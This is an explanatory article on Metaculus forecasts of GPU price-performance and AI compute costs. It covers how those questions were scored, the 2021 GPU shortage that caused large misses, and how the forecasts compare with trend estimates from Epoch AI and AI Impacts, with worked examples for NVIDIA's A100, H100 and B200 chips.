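# Metaculus forecasts of GPU price-performance and compute costs

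## How Metaculus asks about the price of computing

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform whose users assign probabilities to future events. The site combines their forecasts into one and scores each user once the outcome is known. Since 2018 it has hosted questions on how much GPU performance a dollar will buy on a later date, or how many dollars a fixed amount of performance will cost.

Most of the interest in these questions comes from AI. Training an AI model takes a huge number of simple arithmetic steps, and the number a developer can afford is a product of two things:

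training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A developer with $10 million who gets 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar can run 10²⁴ FLOP. If the price of computing then halves, the same $10 million buys 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Estimating when a very large training run will become affordable therefore requires forecasts of both prices and budgets.

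### The units

FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip does per second. A gigaflop is a billion operations per second and a teraflop is a trillion. The chips discussed here are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built for video games. Our World in Data calls them the dominant hardware for AI.

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price, usually in FLOP/s per dollar. FLOP per dollar sounds like the same thing and isn't. It is the total work a dollar buys over the whole time the chip is in use:

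FLOP per dollar = (FLOP/s × utilisation × lifetime in seconds) ÷ (purchase price + running costs)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's top speed that real work achieves. *2015 FLOPS prices*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, can illustrate the conversion. The cheapest hardware the project knew of in April 2015 cost about $3 per gigaflop. Spread over three years, that comes to $1.1 × 10⁻¹³ for one FLOP/s sustained for an hour. That is equivalent to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, on the generous assumptions that the machine never idles and that electricity is free. At 40% utilisation, the figure drops to 1.3 × 10¹⁶.

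A speed in FLOP/s also means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but makes the numbers less precise. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* reported in February 2018 that tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips, seemed to cost about $1 per gigaflop. It was unclear whether this meant single precision (32 bits) or double (64), so the price was hard to compare with others.

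Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area, and it doesn't take price into account. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that transistor counts double about every two years. Denser chips can do more work, but whether the buyer gets more computing per dollar depends on what the manufacturer charges for each square millimetre.

### One question from start to finish

Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* is a group of questions about the best available GPU at several dates. It is a good example because the questions for the first two dates had different kinds of resolution.

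This question uses the G3D Mark, a graphics card's score on a 3D test from the benchmarking company PassMark. PassMark's *Price Performance* chart divides each card's score by the lowest price among its affiliated retailers, and the company reviews scores and prices daily. A card that scores 12,000 and sells for $300 gets 40 G3D Marks per dollar. Much of this measure's appeal is that it is easy to look up. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend regularly published public data, and moderators normally reject any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. But the G3D Mark measures how well a card draws 3D scenes rather than how many FLOP/s it performs, and this is quite different from how fast a data-centre chip trains a neural network. Because the score is divided by the retail price, a shortage that raises prices also lowers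 the figure, even if no chip has changed.

Each question also has a range, which for the group's first date, in June 2021, ran from 35 to 95 with both ends open. Forecasters can put some probability beyond an open end but not beyond a closed one. Under the guidelines, an end should be open if there is even a small chance of a result beyond it, and the range should be wide enough to make such a result very unlikely "but no wider".

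Forecasters enter a probability distribution by dragging a slider that moves and stretches a bell curve, or by adding several curves and giving each a weight. Metaculus combines these distributions into the community prediction, which it describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. When a question first opens, the site hides this prediction for a while so that the first few guesses don't anchor later ones. It then displays the median with the 25th and 75th percentiles. For June 2021, the median was 63.92, and the community gave even odds that the answer would fall between the 25th percentile, 60.78, and the 75th, 67.6. It put 0.3% of the probability below 35 and 1.4% above 95.

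Forecasting stops on the close date, which may be long before the result is known. Entrants had two months from the launch in mid-December 2020, so forecasts for June 2021 closed about four months before that date.

When the date arrives, an administrator checks the source and resolves the question, usually to a number, in this case 40.8. If the result lies beyond an open end of the range, the question resolves to "below lower bound" or its upper equivalent. Metaculus shows "below lower bound" for the group's second date, whose range started at 40, so a reader who wants the exact figure has to find it elsewhere.

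The remaining outcome is "ambiguous", for cases where the facts are unclear, perhaps because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. If a source disappears, administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the question's text forbids this. In April 2023 Metaculus added a separate category, "annulled", for questions where the facts were clear but the wording was flawed or an assumption did not hold. Before then, "ambiguous" covered both cases, so an older question marked "ambiguous" could be either. Metaculus does not score ambiguous or annulled questions.

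### The two scores

Both of the scores now in use build on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. On a numerical question the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome, its probability density, takes the place of the probability. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the baseline score as

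baseline score = 100 × [ln(density at the outcome) − ln(baseline)] ÷ 2

The baseline is the density of a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly, on a range rescaled to length 1. That density is 1 when both ends of the range are closed. Each open end takes 5% of the flat forecast's probability, so the density is 0.95 with one open end and 0.9 with two. A forecaster who does only as well as the flat forecast scores zero. Metaculus chose the division by 2 so that numerical and yes/no questions give roughly the same average score. Metaculus also keeps every forecast's density between 0.01 and about 35, which limits baseline scores on numerical questions to between −230 and +183. The average was +13 as of November 2023.

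The June 2021 forecast shows the risk of a narrow distribution. If we treat the scale as linear, the density in the middle half of the community's distribution averaged about 4.4, so a result there would have earned a baseline score of roughly +79. The actual result of 40.8 scored −158.9, meaning the community's density there was about one twenty-fourth of the flat forecast's.

Metaculus collects no curve beyond an open end of a question's range, so it scores a result there like a yes/no question, on the total probability the forecaster placed past the bound. For the group's second date, the result fell below 40, where the community had placed 2.0%, and the community's final baseline score was −63.7. That fits a comparison with the 5% that a flat forecast puts there, which gives 100 × (ln 0.02 − ln 0.05) ÷ 2, or about −46, for the last forecast. The published score also averages over earlier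 forecasts. A comparison with 50%, as on an ordinary yes/no question, would give about −464. A result outside the range can therefore lower scores much less than a result inside it where forecasters placed almost no probability.

The peer score replaces the flat forecast with the other people on the question:

peer score = 100 × average, over all other forecasters, of [ln(own density) − ln(other's density)]

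All forecasters' peer scores on a question add up to zero. With densities between 0.01 and 35, the published formula allows scores up to about +816. Metaculus gives the maximum for numerical questions as +408, so it evidently halves these scores too, although the formula omits this step.

Suppose three people forecast a question with two open ends, and their densities at the outcome are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. All three were badly wrong:

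| Density at the outcome | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −156 | +35 |
| 0.02 | −190 | −17 |
| 0.02 | −190 | −17 |

The first forecaster gets a respectable peer score for being somewhat less wrong than the others. The community prediction for June 2021 had a similar result, with a baseline score of −158.9 and a peer score of +10.4. The community prediction normally gets a positive peer score, since a median tends to beat most of the individual forecasts that go into it. For someone who wants to use the forecast in a model, the baseline score and the distance between the median and the result are more useful than the peer score.

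Both scores are averages over time. A forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the time before a user's first forecast counts as zero. Metaculus adopted these scores in November 2023, after many of the questions were written. Before that, users earned points under a system that rewarded both absolute accuracy and beating the crowd. The baseline and peer scores on the June 2021 question were therefore calculated retrospectively, and nobody who forecast it was trying to maximise them.

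### Doubling times

Forecasts for different dates, or in different units, are easier to compare as growth rates. If a quantity grows by some ratio over t years, its doubling time is

T = t ÷ log₂(ratio)

If a dollar buys 20 units of performance in one year and 50 units four years later, performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 2.5. The base-2 logarithm of 2.5 is 1.32, so the doubling time is 4 ÷ 1.32, or about three years. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports its results as doubling times.

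The formula is sensitive to small changes when the period is short. Growth of 20% in one year means a doubling time of 3.8 years, and growth of 10% means 7.3 years, so a temporary discount on one popular card could nearly halve the estimate. If the quantity falls, the ratio is below 1 and T is negative, and the absolute value of T is the time the quantity takes to halve.

### Where the questions came from

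Metaculus staff launch many of the site's questions, but any logged-in user can propose one, which moderators then review and edit. The early hardware questions were posted individually and measured different things. Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop of computing* (2018) opened in July 2018 and measured the inverse of price-performance, cost per unit of speed, on a range from 0.1 to 100. It closed on January 1, 2019 and resolved as "ambiguous".

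Questions that rely on "tabulated" figures have a weakness, because somebody has to maintain the table. *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (AI Impacts, 2015) shows the sort of table available at the time, copied from Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware configurations. AI Impacts checked a few entries and had trouble verifying at least one. The list also seemed to mix theoretical top speeds with measured ones, and a single optimistic entry is enough to set a "lowest cost".

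Barnett (2020) avoided the trouble with prices in *What will the top GPU score be on Passmark on January 1st* by asking only for the highest score on the chart at the start of 2021, whatever the card's price. That question is simple to resolve, but it doesn't measure what a budget can buy. Metaculus' *What will be the relative performance of a $400 GPU* (2024) instead fixes the price. It concerns a $400 NVIDIA card in December 2030, on a scale where the company's RTX 4060 scores 100. The $400 is in nominal 2030 dollars, so six years of inflation will reduce what it can buy.

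The G3D Mark group is part of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a tournament with $50,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. It also recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, a second forecasting company, to collaborate on the project. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021) dates the award to March 2021. Open Philanthropy listed hardware and supercomputing among the themes, along with benchmark performance, research trends and economic impact.

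In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis for Open Philanthropy, Prieto (2023) counted 111 questions. He put the hardware questions in a "compute" category, which included the speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and gave "top GPU performance in FLOP/$" as an example. The FLOP/$ description is imprecise, since the GPU questions described above use G3D Marks, not FLOP.

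Under Metaculus's published rules, the tournament had three rounds of about 30 questions each, looking 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The top five forecasters shared $7,000 in the 6-month round, $9,000 in the 12-month round and $7,500 in the 24-month round. Another $20,000 went to the top five across all rounds, and $6,500 was for the best essays on AI's long-term future. To qualify for a round's prize, an entrant had to forecast every question in it.

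That requirement also covered questions that would resolve only after the judging. Metaculus called these "out-of-sample" and wanted them for a dataset that would show how accuracy changes with the time horizon. It told entrants that these might be the most important questions for understanding the future of AI, and it tracked everyone's performance on them. But they didn't affect the tournament ranking, so an entrant could forecast a price for a distant year with little thought and lose no prize money.

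## What the forecasts said and what happened

Metaculus users expected a dollar to buy far more graphics performance in 2021 and early 2022 than it did. They also overestimated raw computing power, which doesn't depend on price, but by much less.

| What users forecast | Median (25th to 75th percentile) | Result | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest teraflop in 2018 ($) | 26.5 (17.2 to 41.6) | ambiguous | none | none |
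| PassMark's top GPU score, 1 January 2021 | 25,400 | 25,382 | – | – |
| G3D Marks per dollar, 14 June 2021 | 63.9 (60.8 to 67.6) | 40.8 | −158.9 | +10.4 |
| G3D Marks per dollar, 14 January 2022 | 68.1 (61.2 to 75.3) | below 40 | −63.7 | +35.6 |
| Total speed of the TOP500, June 2021 (exaflops) | 3.17 (2.90 to 3.76) | 2.80 | +14.8 | +8.7 |
| Largest AI training run by 14 January 2022 (petaflop/s-days) | 16,980 (7,718 to 37,330) | 13,500 | +26.7 | +24.5 |
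| Mean yearly growth of the TOP500's total speed, three years to November 2023 | 51.4% (37.1% to 66.6%) | 38% | +27.4 | +0.7 |

The TOP500 lists the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Metaculus resolved the 2018 question on the cheapest teraflop, which had 47 forecasters, as ambiguous, for reasons that are unclear. The question may have relied on a Wikipedia price table with no entry for 2018, which would have left the administrator with no price to look up. The last entry in AI Impacts' copy of that table dates from October 2017. Flawed wording is another possible reason, since "ambiguous" also covered that at the time.

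### The GPU questions

Forecasting for the second date, January 2022, closed in mid-March 2021, a month later than for the first. Users expected G3D Marks per dollar to rise by about 7% between the two dates, but the figure fell by 43%, from 40.8 to 23.2. The median forecast of 68.1 was almost three times the actual value, an error whose size the label "below lower bound" doesn't show.

The community's earlier forecasts for the second date were also worse than its final one. Metaculus published a time-averaged score of −63.7, but the final forecast, which put 2% of the probability below 40, would have scored about −46 if held throughout. Keeping 1.4% there throughout would have scored about −64, so the community must have put less than 2% there for much of the time. For instance, half the period at 1% and half at 2% gives −63. The high peer score means that most individual forecasters gave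 the outcome even less probability than the community did.

Barnett's question about the top score on PassMark's chart had a community forecast of 25,400, and the result was 25,382, an error of less than 0.1%. This is weak evidence that people can forecast performance but not prices, because the question stayed open until 30 December 2020, two days before the result, and by then anyone could read the answer off the chart.

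Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* allows a fairer comparison. Forecasts for June 2021 closed more than four months ahead, slightly earlier than those for the first GPU question. The median was 13% too high, compared with 57% for the GPU question. For January 2022, the closest match is Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. Its forecasts closed a year ahead, and the median was about a quarter too high. Forecasts of GPU value for the same day were far less accurate, even though they closed two months later.

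Forecasters were also mildly optimistic about raw performance on two other questions. The median forecast for Metaculus' *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate of the sum* was 51.4% a year, a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Actual growth was 38%, a doubling time of about 2.2 years. *When will the first exaflop performer appear* (Greg, 2017) asked when a computer would first reach one exaflop. The median of the 81 forecasters was August 2020, and the machine arrived in May 2022. Users thus tended to expect progress too soon even on questions that didn't involve price, but the errors were small enough that most of these forecasts still beat a forecast of no change.

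### The 2021 shortage

The best value on the market fell by 43% in seven months, almost certainly because prices rose or the cheap cards sold out. If price accounts for the whole error, the best-value card cost 57% more than forecasters had assumed in June 2021, and nearly three times as much as they had assumed in January 2022.

Prieto, discussing his tournament analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributed the price spikes to supply-chain disruption after COVID and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both of which he considered temporary. TechBuyersGuru's *The Video Card Rankings (2021)* fits this account. It referred to the "increasingly-fictional MSRP" (manufacturer's suggested retail price) and found that the best deals came on launch day, if shops had cards in stock.

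Another Metaculus question helps to date the end of the shortage. NavinF (2022), in *When will used/pre-owned RTX30 series Nvidia GPUs suitable for deep learning sell*, asked when second-hand cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 series would cost less than the retail price. The question opened on 11 February 2022, four weeks after the date of the second GPU result, when used cards were selling for more than the retail price. The median forecast was August 2023, almost 18 months away. Used cards fell below the retail price on 31 May 2022, less than four months after the question opened.

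GPU value then recovered. A third question in the Metaculus group resolved at 80.1, most likely for 14 February 2023, the date of the tournament's other two-year questions. This result can't be scored without its forecast, but it can be compared with the earlier ones. If value had grown steadily at the rate implied by the medians for June 2021 and January 2022, it would have reached about 77 by February 2023. The actual figure was slightly higher, which suggests that users had the underlying trend about right and that the shortage accounts for most of the miss. However, a glut after the shortage could have pushed the third result above the trend, and the comparison depends on the date being right.

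The shortage helps explain the results, but it does less to excuse the scores. The June 2021 distribution was very narrow, and anyone who had allowed a 5% or 10% chance of a serious price spike would have lost much less. Forecasters on the second-hand question made the opposite error, expecting high prices to last much longer than they did. People who assume that current prices will continue would tend to make both errors, but this is thin evidence because the second-hand question had only 15 forecasters.

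A question could avoid the effects of a shortage by using launch prices, which Technical City's *GPU price to performance ranking* lists. But in 2021, a ranking like that would have shown good value that few buyers could get, and anyone budgeting for computation has to pay the market price.

### The tournament as a whole

Prieto's analysis covers the 69 of 111 tournament questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He scored the "Metaculus prediction", a proprietary aggregate that differs from the community prediction, as it stood when each question closed. Its medians for the two GPU questions were 62.9 and 68.8, so the choice of aggregate makes little difference there. His logarithmic scale gives a flat forecast zero, and higher scores are better.

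The mean score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one. Prieto found no overall bias when he pooled all the questions, but this was because errors in different categories cancelled out. Users underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. They overestimated progress in compute and the number of research papers. Scores were no worse on questions that took longer to resolve or had fewer forecasters.

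The GPU shortage appears to explain only a small part of the low overall mean. In Prieto's data, the two GPU questions scored −8.07 and −5.67, by far the worst of the 69, but leaving them out raises the overall mean only from 0.70 to 0.93, still well short of 2.17. The effect is much larger in the compute category, where the ten questions average about −0.6 with the GPU pair and about +1.0 without it.

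The forecasts still look too optimistic about compute. Two of the other eight questions concern the United States' share of supercomputing, which has little to do with progress. On the remaining six, the median forecast was always too high, by between 11% and 81%. These six are closer to two independent observations than six, because four use successive editions of the TOP500 and the other two concern the largest training run at two dates. A single slow period for supercomputers would affect all four TOP500 questions.

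Prieto cautioned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results. He doubted that the TOP500 is very informative about AI, since most of its machines run numerical simulations and some of the fastest have no GPUs. He also noted that most of the questions had resolved by the time ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, or shortly afterwards. In the forum discussion he was 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but he thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker, partly because of the GPU price spikes.

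Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, objected to the comparison with the rest of the site. Many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. A forecast made a year ahead will normally score worse than one made a week ahead, so comparing scores at the close is unfair to the tournament. He suggested using time-averaged scores instead, though he guessed the results would be qualitatively similar. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

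Prieto's finding that longer waits didn't hurt accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because even the shortest wait among his 69 questions was about four months. If many other Metaculus questions close days or weeks before their results, as Barnett's did, the tournament data can't show how much easier those are to forecast.

Mühlbacher also argued that beating a flat forecast 70% of the time is better than it sounds. For example, a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice gives the totals from 5 to 9 a higher probability than the flat forecast does, and all the others a lower one. The total falls between 5 and 9 only two times in three, so even a perfect forecaster "loses to chance" on a third of the rolls. Prieto replied that people who know something as useful as the odds on two dice should compare themselves with those odds rather than with a flat forecast.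 He had assumed that a flat forecast was the best simple alternative for the tournament questions.

An earlier set of Metaculus questions on AI ran in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts. Its 11 resolved numerical questions averaged 1.766. This could mean that who takes part matters more than the subject, or equally that the earlier questions were easier. With only 11 questions, it's hard to tell.

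### What users expect next

Two later questions in the G3D Mark group were still open in November 2024. The Metaculus median was 213 for the earlier date (middle half 134 to 286) and 236 for the later one (middle half 156 to 352). These medians are 1.4 and 1.6 doublings above the last result of 80.1. In both forecasts the 75th percentile is more than double the 25th, whereas in the June 2021 forecast it was only 11% higher. The longer horizon justifies some of the widening in these ranges, and the experience of 2021 may have contributed.

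The results will depend partly on how PassMark lists unusual cards. PassMark publishes one value ranking of cards currently on sale and another of all cards, and it marks some prices as the last ones seen from its retailers. An old card with an outdated price could therefore appear to be good value even if nobody can buy it. AI Impacts, which has used PassMark's records to track value over time, advises against relying on the cheapest entries in data like this.

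The question on a $400 NVIDIA card in December 2030 gives a clearer growth rate. Metaculus shows a median of 241, where the RTX 4060 scores 100, and the middle half runs from 183 to 329. The RTX 4060 came out in mid-2023, about seven and a half years before the target date, so the implied doubling time for performance is

7.5 ÷ log₂(2.41) ≈ 5.9 years

The two cards have different prices, so this figure has to be adjusted to give performance per dollar. If the RTX 4060 cost $300, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 2.41 × 300/400, or 1.81, and the doubling time would be about 8.8 years. The 25th and 75th percentiles give doubling times of about 16 and 6 years.

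Inflation makes these figures look worse than they are. At 2.5% a year, $400 in December 2030 would be worth about $332 in mid-2023 money, and the median would imply a doubling time of about 6.7 years in constant dollars. Either doubling time is very slow by historical standards. AI Impacts found that costs in the Wikipedia table had fallen by a factor of ten roughly every five years, or halved about every year and a half.

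The $400 forecast is weak evidence, though, since it comes from six people. It also covers one manufacturer at one price, and the best value in 2030 may well come from another manufacturer or at another price.

### Transistor density

Metaculus has at least one question on transistor density, but it concerns China's chip industry rather than the world's best chips. In *Will a Chinese fab achieve a process with a density of greater* (2023), users estimate the chance that a Chinese factory will exceed 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. The forecast was 79% in November 2025, with 29 forecasters. It later fell to 21%, with 44 forecasters, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will any Chinese semiconductor foundry have 20% or more global semiconductor market*.

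A technical analysis from June 2026 may help explain the drop. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that the newest process from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, matches the density of N6, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Common estimates put N6 at around 115 million transistors per square millimetre, so SMIC would need another large increase in density within months.

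Users are more optimistic about the longer term. The same list gives a 93% chance that a Chinese factory will reach a 5-nanometre process or better by 2030, 77% for 3 nanometres and 36.8% for 2 nanometres. None of these forecasts covers price, and higher density doesn't guarantee a lower price. SMIC reached its current density by relying heavily on multi-patterning, which prints a single layer of the chip in several passes, and each extra pass adds to the cost.

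## How the forecasts compare with real AI chips

The G3D Mark questions are about graphics cards, while the largest AI models run on data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100 and B200. The cost of computing on data-centre chips has fallen faster than Metaculus users expect graphics cards to improve. The size of the difference depends heavily on the number format and on whose price one uses.

### Estimates of the trend

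Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of how fast GPU price-performance improves in 2022. It merged two datasets to get 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021, then divided each model's peak FP32 speed by its price. A straight line fitted to the results on a logarithmic scale gave a doubling time of 2.46 years. The 26 GPUs in the data that were common in machine-learning research improved faster, but Epoch suspected this was because researchers had bought better cards over time, and it preferred a figure of about 2.5 years.

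AI Impacts had earlier found slower progress. AI Impacts (2017) tracked cards near the top of old copies of PassMark's value chart, so it is the closest historical match to the Metaculus G3D Mark questions. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used retail prices and found very different rates of progress for different kinds of arithmetic. Progress was fastest for fused multiply-adds, which combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. AI Impacts thought this might be a one-off catch-up, as manufacturers gave more of each chip to 16-bit arithmetic.

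Epoch AI's newest estimate covers 24 AI chips and weights them by sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance means operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as the same performance.

| Estimate | What it covers | Measure (per dollar) | Doubling time (years) |
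|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | near-best value on PassMark's chart | PassMark score | 3.7 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | near-cheapest GPUs at retail, 2011–2020 | FP32 | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | the same, 2015–2020 | 16-bit | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | the same, 2015–2020 | 16-bit fused multiply-add | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | all 470 GPUs | FP32 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) |
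| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 GPUs with the best value in their month | FP32 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) |
| Epoch AI, newest | AI chips sold 2023–2025 | operations × bits | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, except for the last, which is 90%.

The newest figure equals growth of 49% a year, but growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200. Nearly all of the growth came from buyers switching chips. The H100's own performance per dollar rose by just 25% over the three years, because of a lower price and general inflation. Twelve quarters that include one big switch are a weak basis for a long-term trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, with Blackwell continuing the pattern.

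Epoch AI keeps a dataset of more than 180 AI chips for comparing generations. It includes chips that developers have used to train a notable model and chips that their makers clearly designed for machine learning. Speeds come from datasheets, and launch prices come from sources such as news reports and price archives. To compare leading data-centre GPUs, Epoch AI divides the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the figure includes a share of the cost of the server and its connections. It then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry.

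### Three NVIDIA chips

A calculation for the A100 (2020), H100 (2022) and B200 (2024) shows how much the number format matters. The speeds come from NVIDIA's specifications. Many of NVIDIA's headline figures assume "sparsity", in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model. The table uses the "dense" figures, which don't assume this and are usually half as high.

Prices are harder to find because most data-centre chips have no single list price. Epoch AI estimates them from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of large orders. It puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, and its data imply about $12,000 for the A100. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a gross margin of about 80% on the chip, which implies a price of around $32,000.

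The table gives gigaflops per dollar, with the chip's peak speed in teraflops in brackets.

| Chip and assumed price | FP32 | Dense BF16 | Lowest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, $12,000 | 1.6 (19.5) | 26 (312) | 26 (312, BF16) |
| H100, $30,000 | 2.2 (67) | 33 (990) | 66 (1,979, FP8) |
| B200, $32,000 | 2.3 (75) | 70 (2,250) | 281 (9,000, FP4) |
| Gain from A100 to B200 | 1.4× | 2.7× | 10.8× |
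| Doubling time | 7.6 years | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |

The doubling time calculated from the same three chips at the same prices can thus range from 1.2 to 7.6 years. "Lowest format" is also ambiguous, because the A100 can do 1,248 trillion operations per second on 4-bit integers, which aren't floating-point numbers. If 4-bit integers count, the gain from the A100 to the B200 in the last column falls from 10.8 to 2.7, the same as for BF16.

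The FP4 gain is real for developers who can use it. *NVIDIA B200*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, describes FP4 as mainstream for running leading open models, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with FP8. But chip designers can't keep halving the length of the numbers, and Epoch thinks developers have already taken most of the easy gains. NVIDIA can still devote more of each chip to FP4. Its preliminary specifications for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, give 3.9 times the B200's dense FP4 speed but only 1.8 times its BF16 speed. The BF16 column is probably the safest guide for a forecast ten or twenty years ahead, and its 2.8 years is close to Epoch's long-run figure.

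Uncertain prices are another source of error. Epoch gives $34,000 for the H100 at its release and $26,000 for 2025. Epoch's sales data imply about $37,000 for each GPU in the GB200, which combines two Blackwell GPUs with a CPU. The gain in BF16 performance per dollar from the H100 to the B200 ranges from 1.6 to 2.4 times, depending on which of these prices one uses. At 2025 prices, the B200 was slightly worse value than the H100 in FP32. A company that orders 100,000 chips may well pay an undisclosed price.

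### Why a graphics score is a poor guide

AI Impacts found that the best-value GPU of 2017 cost about $0.03 per gigaflop in FP32, or 33 gigaflops per dollar, which is 14 times the B200's gigaflops per dollar in the table. AI developers still buy B200s, largely for qualities that FP32 speed and graphics scores don't measure.

Tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in a single instruction, are the most important of these. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications. Tensor cores make the H100 about 15 times as fast in dense BF16 as in ordinary FP32. A benchmark that draws 3D scenes is a poor test of these circuits, and its scores reflect little or none of the speedup from a new format like FP4.

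AI chips also need a lot of fast memory and fast links to each other, since a large model may not fit on one chip. NVIDIA lists 192 gigabytes of memory for Blackwell and 80 for the H100, and Blackwell has more than twice the memory bandwidth and links between GPUs that are twice as fast. Better memory and links raise the price without adding FLOP/s, so even an accurate FLOP/s figure can understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

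Price-performance also depends on the seller's margin. If NVIDIA halved the price of the B200, it would still charge about two and a half times what the chip costs to make, and price-performance would double without any technical progress. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's actual margins are probably below 80%, because it sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems, which likely have lower margins. In Epoch's sales data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 1.8 times for the GB200. The TPU's lead is partly due to Epoch using what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the chip's price, which doesn't include a markup like NVIDIA's.

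Our World in Data's popular chart, *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), has some of the same problems as the graphics score. It draws on Epoch's dataset and covers GPUs that developers used to train major AI models or that were designed for machine learning. It uses FP32 speeds and purchase prices in 2024 dollars, so it misses most of the improvement in the table above. An earlier version, *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024), included many consumer cards and the A100 but neither the H100 nor any Blackwell chip. Our World in Data adjusts for inflation with consumer prices because it lacks an index specific to AI, so the adjusted prices reflect what else the money could have bought.

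### More transistors, but not cheaper ones

Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100's 80 billion, mostly because it joins two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. The chips are two years apart, so the number of transistors per chip had a doubling time of about a year and a half, faster than Moore's law. Each Blackwell die has only 30% more transistors than the H100's single die, which is about the same size. At that rate, transistor density would take more than five years to double.

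A chip's speed depends as much on what its transistors do as on how many it has. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, and it is 12% faster in FP32, 2.3 times as fast in BF16 and 4.5 times as fast in each chip's lowest-precision format. The B300 has the same number of transistors as the B200 and uses the same manufacturing process, but NVIDIA increased its dense FP4 speed by 50% and cut its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, by about 97%.

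Epoch AI's cost estimates show why denser silicon has little direct effect on the price. Epoch assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a 12-inch wafer and that each of the B200's two dies measures about 800 square millimetres. A wafer holds roughly 64 dies of that size. If 60% of them work, the two dies in a B200 cost about $890. At a yield of 40%, the bottom of Epoch's range, they would cost about $1,330.

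The memory costs far more, at $2,900, and the packaging that joins it to the dies costs another $1,100. If a new process doubled the density and NVIDIA used it to fit the same circuits into half the area, with the same yield and wafer price, it would save about $450 on a chip that sells for around $32,000. The larger benefit of density is that it lets a designer put more computing power on each chip.

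### Renting got dearer in 2026

Many AI developers rent their chips by the hour, and rents don't have to follow the trend in purchase prices. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though most observers had expected H100 rents to drop considerably once Blackwell became widely available.

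SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also publishes a composite index that combines contract prices with the prices on cloud companies' websites. The figures below, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, are in dollars per hour for one H100.

| Month | One-year contract (25th to 75th percentile) | Composite index |
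|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| December 2025 | 1.45–2.00 | 2.81 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – |

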